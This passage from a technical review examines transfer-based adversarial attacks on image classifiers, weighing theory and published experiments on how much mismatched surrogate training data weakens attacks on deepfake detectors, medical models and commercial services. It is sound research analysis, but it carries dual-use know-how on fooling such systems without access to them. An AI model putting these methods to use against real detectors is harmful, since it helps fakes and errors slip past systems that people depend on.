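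The lemma also does not apply directly to attacks, because two models can agree on every natural image and still respond differently to the small artificial changes an attacker uses. The cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of two accurate CIFAR-10 networks shows how different gradients can be even when the data are the same.

Jalwana and colleagues support the corollary with heat maps of the image regions that matter most to models with different numbers of classes. The maps differ, but they don't show how much the difference reduces transfer. The two statements are best read as reasons to vary the data and the class list in an experiment. Hypothesis 1 is more useful to a tester because it specifies a quantity to measure.

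### A lower bound on transfer

The calculation with the cosine assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on transfer that allows for curvature, and Zhang and colleagues adapt it. For them, an attack transfers if both models label the original image correctly and both mislabel the altered one. In the corrected version of their proof, the probability of this is at least

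(1 − α) − (γₛ + γₜ) − [ε(1 + α) − cₛ(1 − α)] / (ε − cₜ) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − cₜ)] · √(2 − 2S)

The terms are:

- 1 − α is the minimum share of altered images that fool the surrogate.
- γₛ and γₜ are the error rates of surrogate and target on unaltered images.
- ε is the budget, here a limit on the overall length of the change.
- S is the lowest gradient similarity at any image in the distribution.
- cₛ is the least distance that a change must move along the surrogate's gradient to fool it. It is larger for a smoother surrogate.
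- cₜ is a distance along the target's gradient that is always enough to fool the target.

If the surrogate errs, the change has moved the image at least cₛ along the surrogate's gradient. The distance moved along the target's gradient can be shorter by at most ε√(2 − 2S), because √(2 − 2S) is the distance between two unit vectors whose cosine similarity is S. If cₛ − ε√(2 − 2S) exceeds cₜ, the target errs too. The rest of the proof turns these distances into probabilities.

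The bound is far too weak to predict real transfer rates. Take a very favourable case in which the attack always fools the surrogate, both models classify every unaltered image correctly, cₛ equals its maximum, ε, and cₜ is close to zero (Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be small). The bound then reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2S). It guarantees 80% transfer at a similarity of 0.98 and 37% at 0.8, but nothing at 0.5 or below. At 0.141 it gives −31%, which any transfer rate satisfies, including the measured 71.4%. The bound also uses the lowest similarity, whereas 0.141 is an average, so the actual bound would be even lower.

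With the other terms in the lower bound fixed, more similar gradients and a smoother surrogate each raise the guaranteed minimum transfer. This bound does not show that an attack with mismatched data must fail. *TRS* also gives an upper bound, which guarantees low transfer only if the gradients are nearly at right angles and both models are smooth. Without smoothness, two decision boundaries can run close together even when the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, so a low measured cosine between the gradients does not prove that the owner's model is safe.

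*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the loss of transfer between a group of surrogates and a group of targets. An image that fools a varied set of surrogates is guaranteed to have some effect on the targets if the two groups respond similarly to altered images. An attacker without access to the target cannot check that condition, and the bound does not quantify how much a given change of data would weaken it.

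### How smoothness offsets lost similarity

A smooth model's gradient changes slowly as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the strongest curvature of the loss at each image, averaged over the data. Lower values mean a smoother model.

The surrogate's smoothness matters because an attack takes many steps away from the original image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients during I-FGSM attacks on tens of surrogate-target pairs, and found that the gradients may become less similar after the first few steps. On a sharply curved surrogate, the attack can succeed with little movement along the original gradient by finding a bend in the loss that the target does not share. A smooth surrogate has few such bends, so the attack must move a long way along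 its gradient to fool it. If the two gradients are even slightly similar, part of that movement also raises the target's loss.

Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating this effect when they trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on the length of its loss gradient, which made it much smoother. Its average cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 hardly changed, going from 0.141 to 0.139, but the share of images that fooled VGG-16 at 8/255 rose from 71.4% to 93.2%.

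Smoothness may also make the surrogate depend less on which images the attacker collected. Demontis and colleagues examine how much a surrogate's loss at a given image varies when it is retrained on a new sample from the same distribution. If the loss varies a lot, the best attack on one version may work poorly on another. They found that simpler models, whose loss varies less, typically make better surrogates. Their samples all came from one distribution, so this does not show that smoothness helps when the surrogate's data come from a different source than the target's.

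As the perturbation budget grows, a surrogate's gradient similarity to the target predicts transfer less well, and its smoothness predicts transfer better. Across the surrogates that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient similarity and success against VGG-16 fell from 0.92 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The other three targets showed the same pattern. An attacker with poorly matched data should therefore gain more from a smooth surrogate when the budget is large.

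Smoother surrogates do not always transfer better, however. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards weights whose near neighbours also have a low loss. It produced less smooth surrogates than the gradient penalty, but they transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, probably because SAM increased gradient similarity. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, surrogates trained with the gradient penalty transferred better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

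Adversarial training involves the same trade-off. It makes a surrogate smoother but gradually less similar to ordinary targets, so training with a small perturbation budget helps transfer, while training with a large one hurts it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes the benefit to features that adversarially trained models share because they rely more on whole objects and less on local texture. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models tend to be sensitive to the same parts of an image, while ordinary models showed almost no such overlap with each other or with adversarially trained ones. A robust surrogate may therefore owe its success against robust targets to shared features as well as to smoothness.

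While crafting the image, an attacker can also look for regions where the surrogate's loss is flat. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) relates this flatness around the altered image to a limit on how much the target's loss can differ from the surrogate's.

Smoothness cannot make up for disagreement between the gradients. In the sign example, the target is linear and so has no curvature, yet an attack with 60% sign agreement loses four fifths of its effect.

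## How much transfer is lost when the training data differ

Theory gives reasons to expect a loss of transfer but no estimate of its size. Measuring the loss requires attacking one target with two surrogates that differ only in their training data. Few published experiments come close to this design, and their results vary widely. In the best-controlled comparison, sharing training data with the target raised one attack's success rate by about 3 percentage points and another's by 19.

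### Scraped photographs compared with ImageNet

Jalwana and colleagues came closest to testing the attack a real outsider could make. They trained surrogates on photographs scraped from the web, trained perturbation generators against groups of these surrogates, and measured how much the perturbations lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack using surrogates with the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy drop in percentage points.

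| Surrogates attacked together | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

With 24 classes, the scraped-data surrogates fell short of the ImageNet ones by 3.91, 10.37 and 13.82 points, keeping 81% to 93% of the effect. In the last row, the 14-class surrogates did better than the 24-class ones, narrowing the gap to 10.91 points. At face value, an attacker without the training data loses rather little of the effect.

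However, the surrogates behind these gaps differed in more than their photographs. The ImageNet surrogates were trained on 1,000 classes, including every class of the target, while the scraped set had only 24, ten of which are not in the target's list. The ImageNet surrogates also had more than a million training photographs, while the scraped set had about 1,000 per class. If a longer class list or a larger training set helps the attacker, it explains part of each gap, and the change of photographs reduced transfer by less than the table suggests. A cleaner test would train two sets of surrogates on the 15 shared classes, with 1,000 photographs per class, using web photographs for one set and ImageNet photographs for the other.

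The gaps are also imprecise. Jalwana and colleagues report no perturbation budget, repeated runs or error bars for these tests. A large budget would hide differences between surrogates, because almost any surrogate works if the attacker can change the image enough. They also measured transfer on only six classes. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so if they used those, each target was tested on about 300 photographs, and a gap of 3.91 points could easily be chance.

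The reported results also don't include the targets' accuracy on clean images, which limits how far accuracy can drop. For example, a classifier that starts at 75% and loses 71.93 points has only 3.07% accuracy left, so a stronger attack could barely increase the drop. If the ImageNet surrogates came this close to the limit, the gap understates their advantage.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The text mentions 25 classes and lists 25 names, but the tables of transfer results give 24, presumably for the same models. According to the caption for the scraped-data results, each figure is the average for a larger and a smaller generator. But the figure for a single two-class surrogate, 20.51, is the smaller generator's result alone, and the average would be 17.20.

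### Does a surrogate with more classes transfer better?

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that adding classes to the surrogates generally increases transfer. Their clearest evidence is the group of three surrogates in the first row of the table, which lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.63 points with two classes, 40.33 with 14, and 53.89 with 24.

The larger groups give much weaker evidence that more classes help. Going from 14 to 24 classes increased the drop by 2.42 points for the group with two VGG networks but reduced it by 2.91 points for the group with two ResNets. Adding a ResNet-34 to the three 14-class surrogates increased the drop by 20.69 points, more than the extra ten classes did in any group. The results in this table suggest that an attacker choosing between more classes and another network should try the network first.

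Even the rise in the first group could be due to the number of training photographs rather than the class list. Each added class brought about 1,000 more photographs, so a 24-class surrogate was trained on roughly 10,000 more than a 14-class one. Testing the effect of the class list alone would require keeping the total number of photographs fixed.

Jalwana and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, with ImageNet models as surrogates and the scraped-data models as targets. They read the results as showing that transfer improves as the target's number of classes approaches the surrogate's.

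| ImageNet surrogates | 2-class targets | 14-class targets | 24-class targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.79 | 43.87 | 27.31 |
| The first two, with VGG-11 and VGG-16 | not tested | 42.75 | 59.25 |
| All three, with ResNet-34 | not tested | 32.14 | 58.34 |

The first row contradicts this reading, since the drop shrinks by 16.56 points between 14 and 24 classes. The table may also have 27.31 and 32.14 in each other's cells, because it matches the averages that Jalwana and colleagues publish (37.97 for 14-class targets and 49.91 for the largest ones) only if those two figures are swapped. Even after the swap, the drop in the first row shrinks from 43.87 to 32.14. A drop in points also means different things for targets with different numbers of classes, so the reverse attack is a poor test of the claim. The forward attack is a better test because its targets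 stay the same.

### Are two-class targets harder to fool?

Besides the problem of chance accuracy, the claim that two-class models are inherently more robust relies on comparing averages from attacks of unequal strength. The two-class average includes attacks that used only one or two surrogates, while the other averages come from attacks that used three or four. Only the group of three surrogates attacked all the targets, and under its attack the 24-class models lost the fewest points, with or without the swap.

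The 14-class models also don't fit the claim that fewer classes make a model more robust. They lost about 49% of their above-chance accuracy, a smaller share than either the two-class models or the largest ones, but under that claim the share should rise steadily with the number of classes. These results give an owner no reason to replace a classifier with a set of two-class models.

### Pictures from Bing and from Google

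The DUMB tests of Alecci and colleagues covered three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 in each. They then used seven attacks on each of their 72 models and tested the resulting images on all 24 models for the same task. With six alterations that need no surrogate, this made 12,960 tests.

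Architecture mattered most. All the attacks did better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if one was trained on Bing images and the other on Google images. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost failed, even when both models were trained on images from the same source. In the small MNIST experiment of 2013, by contrast, changing the training data reduced transfer more than changing the layers.

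The training method may explain part of this. Alecci and colleagues describe their networks as models for fine-tuning, so models with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. Matching the architecture would then also mean matching the pretraining. The choice of architecture may matter less for an owner who trains from scratch.

The results on class shares are for TIM, the gradient-smoothing attack that transferred best. On the task of telling men from women, TIM always worked on pictures of the minority class when that class made up 20% of the target's training data, whatever the shares in the surrogate's data. Pictures of the majority class were extremely hard to pass off as the minority class. A likely reason is that a model trained on four times as many women as men is biased towards predicting "woman", so a small change to a picture of a man is enough to get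 it misclassified.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in class shares can severely reduce transfer. But the pattern just described held for every surrogate, which suggests that the target's own imbalance matters at least as much. Reporting success separately for each class is therefore more useful than reporting an average, which would hide the difference between near-total success and near-total failure.

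There is less evidence on the effect of image source. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from surrogates trained on Bing images against targets trained on Google images with attacks in the other direction, using the most unequal class shares. For cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates almost overlapped. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained targets succeeded somewhat more often, and those targets were also less accurate on clean images.

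Their Kolmogorov-Smirnov test result seems inconsistent with this description. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. They report a probability of 0.01 for cats and dogs, where the curves overlap, and no figure for men and women, where the curves differ visibly. If each direction supplied 252 success rates (three surrogates, twelve targets and seven attacks), a probability of 0.01 would require a gap of about 15 percentage points somewhere along the curves. The paper may name the wrong task.

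A corrected test would still not show how much transfer is lost to mismatched data, because the surrogate and target data come from different sources in both attack directions. The useful comparison is between Bing and Google surrogates attacking the same Bing-trained target, with architecture and class proportions held fixed. Readers could make this comparison using the raw results that Alecci and colleagues have published.

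### Splitting one dataset in half

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made a similar comparison using photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They split each development set into two equal halves with no patient in common. They trained the target on one half, then attacked it with surrogates trained on the same half, the other half, or a smaller sample of the other half. All the networks started from random weights, so they shared no pretraining. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with a budget of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

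When surrogate and target had the same architecture, training the surrogate on the other half of the data substantially weakened the attack in all three fields. The two halves had the same source and size, so a different sample of patients was enough to reduce transfer. Halving the surrogate's data reduced transfer further for retinal images and X-rays. These results are another reason to doubt that the kind of photograph alone explains the gaps between scraped data and ImageNet.

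When the architectures also differed, changing the training data made a substantial further difference only for retinal images. For X-rays and lymph nodes, a different architecture reduced transfer more than different data did. The losses from architecture and data therefore do not simply add up. When the architectures already differ, mismatched data may reduce transfer only a little further, so a test that always uses mismatched architectures can understate the effect of the training data.

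Pretraining on ImageNet could outweigh both kinds of mismatch. Bortsova and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). They attacked retina models using surrogates with the same architecture and training data as the target. When both networks had started from random weights, the attacks lowered the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. When both had started from ImageNet weights, it fell from 0.94 to 0.00, so the target ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. Even when the pretrained networks had different architectures, the AUC fell to 0.24.

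Lymph-node models showed the reverse, with an AUC under attack of 0.61 for pretrained pairs and 0.41 for the others. Pretraining also hadn't improved their performance on unattacked images. The researchers suggest that the more a task benefits from pretraining, the more pretraining helps the attacker, though three datasets are too few to establish this.

To represent an owner with a small private collection, they also trained targets on only a tenth of one half of the data and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of the other half. The attacks had hardly any effect on targets trained from random weights on these small sets. Pretrained targets did worse under attack in all three fields. An owner with little data usually needs pretraining to get good accuracy, so training from random weights may not be practical, even though it is safer.

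### What shared data add for deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separates these factors on a larger scale. The researchers trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. Four of the sets each contained one kind of fake (swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth combined all four. The researchers used each detector to alter 2,000 fakes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested whether the other 59 classified them as real.

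To measure the effect of training data, they held the architecture and pretraining of both surrogate and target fixed and compared pairs trained on the same fakes with pairs trained on different fakes. They excluded detectors trained on the combined set, which left 132 matched comparisons for each attack. They measured the effects of the other factors in the same way. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the attack success rate.

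| Factor shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family (convolutional network or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of shared training data is 1.7 to 4.7 points with AutoAttack and 14.6 to 23.5 points with CW-EOT, so the difference between the attacks is far larger than the statistical uncertainty. A tester who used only AutoAttack would conclude that keeping the training data private offers almost no protection, and would miss the much larger effect measured with CW-EOT.

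CW-EOT also transferred better overall, with an average success rate of 19.52% compared with 7.21% for the other attack, but its advantage depends partly on data that an outsider may lack. For both attacks, shared pretraining improved transfer more than shared fakes did. The pretraining sets are also training data, and an attacker can often download the same pretrained weights that the owner used.

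These figures don't directly measure how much transfer an outside attacker would lose. All the detectors were trained on the same real images, even in the "different data" pairs, so entirely separate data might reduce transfer further. Those pairs also differed in the kind of fake used for training, so an attacker who collected new examples of the same kind as the target's might lose less. Each configuration was trained only once, so the intervals do not cover the variation between random seeds.

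Overlap between the two training sets did not guarantee transfer either. CW-EOT succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time between detectors trained on edited faces and detectors trained on the combined set, which included all the edited faces. For detectors trained on the other three kinds of fake, transfer to and from the combined-set detectors succeeded 24% to 34% of the time.

The risk can also be serious when average transfer is low. The researchers calculated how many fakes would get through if at least one version, made with any permitted surrogate and either attack, fooled the target. Even after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all the fakes used to train the target, the result was 64.48%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker picks a version that works whenever there is one. For a target trained on one kind of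 fake, 30 surrogates and two attacks give 60 versions of each image, and without feedback from the target the attacker would have to guess which to send.

### When "cross-dataset" does not mean different training data

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the DUMB cases to five deepfake detectors with a budget of 9/255. The surrogates and targets were all trained on one dataset, FaceForensics++, so the results don't measure the effect of mismatched training data. The paper reports separate rates for "cross-dataset" attacks, but in those cases only the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2.

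| Detector used to craft the attack | Source of the attacked images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA (alters pixels and frequencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Another detector | FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| The target itself | Celeb-DF-V2 | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Another detector | Celeb-DF-V2 | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

The fall from 89.8% to 66.7% for PGD is therefore not evidence of how surrogate training data affect transfer. On Celeb-DF-V2 images, attacks crafted on another detector did slightly better than attacks crafted on the target itself, which is hard to explain if these rates measure transfer. The detectors also performed worse on those images before any attack, averaging an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++. The relevant result is the 89.8%, which shows that PGD lost only about 10 points when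 the detector changed but the training data stayed the same. A proper test of data mismatch would retrain the surrogates on Celeb-DF-V2.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the training data for detectors that pass an image through part or all of an image generator and measure how well the output matches the original. They trained or calibrated a detector for each combination of three detection methods and four generators. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, images crafted on a detector for one generator fooled detectors for other generators in almost every case. When the detection method also differed, the targets' average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%.

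That figure overstates the attacker's control. The altered images led the target to put everything in one class, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, rather than to swap the two labels. If the target labels every image fake, an attacker who wants fakes to pass as real has failed. Jiang and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs as the real images throughout, so only the fake half of the training data changed. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on private training data to protect a fragile detection method. All three methods depend on tiny reconstruction errors, and an attacker who can swamp those errors hardly needs to know which fakes the detector was trained on.

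### Tests on commercial services

The training data of commercial services are unknown. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial image-recognition services. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, with 200 starting images for each of two tasks. For object recognition, they trained the surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 photographs per class. Some surrogates were first pretrained on all of ImageNet.

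Averaged over the 162 combinations with ResNet surrogates, the services mislabelled 6% to 23% of the altered object photographs, depending on the service, and gave the same wrong label as the surrogate for 3% to 10%. On the second task, labelling faces as male or female, average error rates ranged from 3% to 12% across the three services that offered it. These rates cover every image sent, including any that a service would have mislabelled without an attack.

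The rates are far below most of those on research models, but there is no way to tell from them how much of the gap comes from the training data. The services also had unknown architectures and much longer lists of labels, and Mao and colleagues had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct. Nobody outside the companies could train a surrogate on the services' own data for comparison.

Among the factors an attacker controls, the choice of attack algorithm mattered more than enriching the surrogate's training data. Randomly transforming the training images or adding adversarial ones changed the average rate of mislabelled objects by about 1 percentage point at most. The best and worst algorithms differed by nearly 13 points, and simple one-step attacks did best.

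## Building a training set without querying the target

An attacker who cannot query the target has to guess what data to train the surrogate on. If the attacker knows the class names, they can find photographs through a web search. Otherwise, they can use a few images, data from another field, or a pretrained model. All of these approaches have worked in published tests, though some of the best-known results rely on data that a real outsider might not have.

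### Scraping photographs by class name

Jalwana and colleagues crawled two million pictures, about 2,000 for each of ImageNet's class names. They checked the pictures by hand only for the 25 classes they used, throwing out about 25% as irrelevant and setting aside about 100 of the rest per class for validation. If the other classes are similar, about one in four labels in the full set is wrong.

Cleaning by hand doesn't help when labels overlap. The first 14 classes are distinct things like tanks, gorillas and submarines, but the other 11 include "bird", "fledgling" and "bunting", and a photograph of a young bunting fits all three. "Pet" likewise fits many pictures of German shepherds. Validation accuracy across six architectures fell from 83–87% with 14 classes to 79–84% with 25, and overlapping labels may explain part of the drop. Only one of the 11 later classes, "cock", is also an ImageNet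 class, which may be why the 25-class surrogates did not transfer consistently better.

Jalwana and colleagues state that their pictures do not overlap with ImageNet, but they describe no check for duplicates. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches, and many were from Flickr, so a crawler that searches Flickr for the same class names could easily retrieve some of the same files. This overlap would make the attack look stronger than it would be for an attacker with none of the target's training data. Within the scraped set, if copies of a picture land in both the training and validation sets, validation accuracy comes out too high and the attacker trusts a poor surrogate.

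A tester can check for both problems by computing a short fingerprint of each picture that changes little under resizing and recompression, then comparing the fingerprints with each other and with those of pictures in public datasets. A tester who works with the target's owner can also compare them with fingerprints of the private training data.

Large differences in validation accuracy between surrogates trained on the same pictures are another warning sign. For "military uniform", two-class networks with different architectures reached 94% and 76%, while the same two architectures reached 99% and 97% for "gorilla". A gap as large as the one for "military uniform" is a good reason to check the photographs and the training run before crafting any attack.

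### Training on twenty images or fewer

A large network can memorise twenty images without learning anything that applies to new ones. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) avoids this by training the surrogate on a task other than classification. "No-box" means that the attacker can neither query the target nor obtain its training set. The attacker has at most 20 images from two classes, including the images to be altered, and trains an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder uses an encoder (Enc) to turn an image into a compact set of features and a decoder (Dec) to turn those features back into an image.

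An autoencoder that merely copies its input needn't learn what distinguishes one class from another. Li, Guo and Chen therefore made the task harder. In two versions, they rotated each picture or cut it into four tiles and shuffled them, and trained the autoencoder to restore the original. With T for the rotation or shuffle, the loss is

average over i of ‖Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖²

These versions need no labels. A third version uses them. The attacker picks one picture from each class as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trains the autoencoder to output the prototype of whichever class the input belongs to:

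average over i of ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽ʸⁱ⁾‖², where yᵢ is 0 or 1

To do its task well, the encoder has to tell the two classes apart. It can then classify an image by checking which prototype its output is closer to. On new images from the two classes, it was 73.1% accurate, compared with 68.5% for an ordinary VGG and 63.7% for an ordinary ResNet trained on equally few images.

FGSM and similar attacks need a classification loss, which an autoencoder lacks. Li, Guo and Chen build one by turning distances into probabilities. If d₀ is the squared distance from the autoencoder's output to the correct prototype and d₁ is the squared distance to the other prototype, the probability of the correct class is e^(−d₀) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁)). When d₀ = 1 and d₁ = 3, this probability is 0.88 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. An attack that swaps the two values lowers the probability to 0.12 and raises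 the loss to 2.13.

The table gives the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered images, with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Plain autoencoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Autoencoder, shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.0% |
| Autoencoder, rotation | 20 | 45.4% |
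| Autoencoder, prototypes | 20 | 33.9% |
| The same with 20 decoders, each with its own prototypes | 20 | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The two attacks differed in more than the surrogate, so the results don't establish that 20 images can replace 1.2 million. Li, Guo and Chen ran 200 steps of I-FGSM on the autoencoders, followed by 100 steps of a method that pushes the encoder's features further in the same direction. They ran 300 steps of plain I-FGSM, which tends to overfit the surrogate, on the ResNet-50. The 20 images also came from ImageNet's validation set, and an outsider would have to find 20 that were equally similar to the target's training data.

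On a commercial service that recognises celebrities, adversarial images made with a surrogate trained on ten faces reduced accuracy from 100% to 15.4%, almost as low as the 14.3% achieved with a surrogate trained on millions of faces. With a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.08, accuracy was 33.7% and 21.9% respectively, so the larger budget had hidden most of the advantage of the large training set.

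Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, added adversarial training to the same kind of autoencoder. Each training step has two parts. The first alters the picture x by a single step of 2/255, in the direction that most increases the autoencoder's reconstruction error, to give x′. The second adjusts the weights to reduce

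‖F(T(x′)) − x‖² + ‖F(T(x)) − x‖² + ‖E(T(x′)) − E(T(x))‖²

Here F is the whole autoencoder and E is its encoder. The first two terms train the autoencoder to restore the picture with and without the alteration, and the last keeps the encoder's features from changing much between the two. Malik and colleagues found that this flattened the loss, which fits the evidence that attacks transfer better from slightly robust, smoother surrogates.

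On the test images of Li, Guo and Chen, at the same budget, the change reduced the average accuracy of seven convolutional networks from 43.7% to 24.8% for shuffled tiles and from 43.3% to 26.9% for rotation. Both label-free versions beat the best labelled version from 2020, which left these networks with 29.3% accuracy. Vision transformers kept a higher average accuracy of 41.1% under the rotation version.

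### Attacking only the early layers

A network's first layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which are much the same in most photographs. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore still trains the surrogate on ordinary classification but attacks only its early layers. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, on average one per class. The attack alters a picture so that its early-layer features move towards those of a "guide" picture from another class.

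The surrogate's early layers still differ from the target's in unknown ways. Sun and colleagues use the fact that, for a first layer with weights w, a change of wA in the weights has the same effect as a change of Ax in the input:

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

The attacker searches for an altered image whose features stay close to the guide image's, even under the worst small shift of both inputs, instead of guessing the target's weights. This assumes that some matrix links the surrogate's weights to the target's.

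With PGD and a budget of 0.1, attacking the whole surrogate reduced the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 67.0% to 50.3%. Attacking the early layers reduced it to 26.7%, and allowing for the worst shift (with a different measure of distance between features) reduced it to 17.4%. PGD on a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet reduced it to 14.3%. The full method lowered accuracy even with few training images, to 39.4% with two, 23.2% with 100 and 14.2% with 10,000. Training the surrogate without labels made little difference, leaving 18.1% accuracy.

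Sun and colleagues also compare the 17.4% accuracy left by their attack with the 29.3% left by that of Li, Guo and Chen, but the two tests probably used images of different difficulty. The weakest attack in the 2020 test still left about 80% accuracy on the same seven architectures, which is higher than the 67.0% that Sun and colleagues measured with no attack. The newer attack left 26% of the starting accuracy, while the older one left between 29% and 36%, depending on the accuracy on unaltered images in that test. The newer attack is still stronger, but by much less than 12 points.

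The reported result was even better, 16.0%, for a surrogate trained on "out-of-distribution" pictures from the STL-10 dataset. But STL-10's pictures came from ImageNet, so this is poor evidence that unrelated photographs would work. The surrogate was also a larger network, a ResNet-50.

### Borrowing data from another domain

A domain is a type of picture and its associated task, such as chest X-rays and their diagnosis. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on paintings, comics or X-rays and used them to alter ImageNet photographs. They report success rates of up to about 99%. The generators that achieved this figure were trained to fool surrogate classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, the target's own training data, so only the generators' training pictures came from another domain.

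A stricter test used a chest X-ray classifier as the surrogate. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, generators trained on X-rays changed 22.0% of the labels assigned by an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 18.1% for Gaussian noise. Training the generator on comics instead, still against the X-ray classifier, changed 33.7%. VGG-19 was easier to fool, at 40.8% for X-rays and 48.5% for comics, compared with 23.6% for noise. An attacker with only X-rays therefore gains very little over Gaussian noise against some targets.

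The method includes a "relativistic" cross-entropy loss, based on how much the alteration changes each class's score. Suppose the correct class and one other score 8 and 2 on the clean picture, and 3 and 3 on the altered one. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the altered picture's tied scores and gives 0.69, while the relativistic version uses the changes, −5 and +1, and gives 6.0. In a test with paintings and a ResNet-152 surrogate trained on ImageNet, the relativistic loss raised the share of changed labels on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%.

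Later work assumes instead that the attacker has ImageNet but knows nothing about the target's task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, argue that the last layer of an ImageNet classifier is too closely tied to its own 1,000 classes. They train a generator to alter pictures so that their features at a middle layer have the lowest possible cosine similarity to those of the clean pictures. Two optional additions make the generator less dependent on ImageNet. One randomly varies the brightness and contrast of the training pictures, because other datasets can differ greatly from ImageNet in both. The other averages the layer's feature maps and gives more weight to the places where the average is high, which reduces the influence of a few maps that respond to the wrong part of the picture.

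Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, trained the surrogate on ImageNet without labels, by making it produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same picture. SimSiam, a standard recipe for this, gave a very poor surrogate, so they removed alterations that affect colour, such as conversion to grey, and filtered fine detail out of the pictures during training. The attack disrupts the features of several layers at once.

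The 16 target classifiers were all trained from random weights on comics, flowers, birds or food, so none shared pretraining with the surrogate. The table gives the average attack success rate for three ways of training the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Training on ImageNet | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 67% | 11% | 65% | 79% |
| Without labels, SimSiam | 26% | 7% | 18% | 41% |
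| Without labels, modified recipe | 84% | 28% | 82% | 94% |

The training recipe matters more than whether the surrogate was trained with labels. Success also depends heavily on the target's task, and an attacker could not have predicted from the method that flowers would be so much harder than birds. Li, Wu and colleagues count any answer other than the true label as a success and report no clean accuracy, so the success rates may include images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. There can't be many of these for flowers, because the weakest surrogate had a success rate of only 7%, but for food they could be a sizeable share of the successes.

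Zhang, Li and colleagues reported better results in 2022 than Naseer and colleagues, but in the same tests Naseer's 2019 generator beat both 2022 versions on average for all four tasks. For birds, it succeeded on 57.4% of pictures, compared with 42.5% for the better 2022 version. The datasets and perturbation budgets differed (the 2022 paper used 10/255), so it makes sense to try both methods.

### Targeting a class that the surrogate lacks

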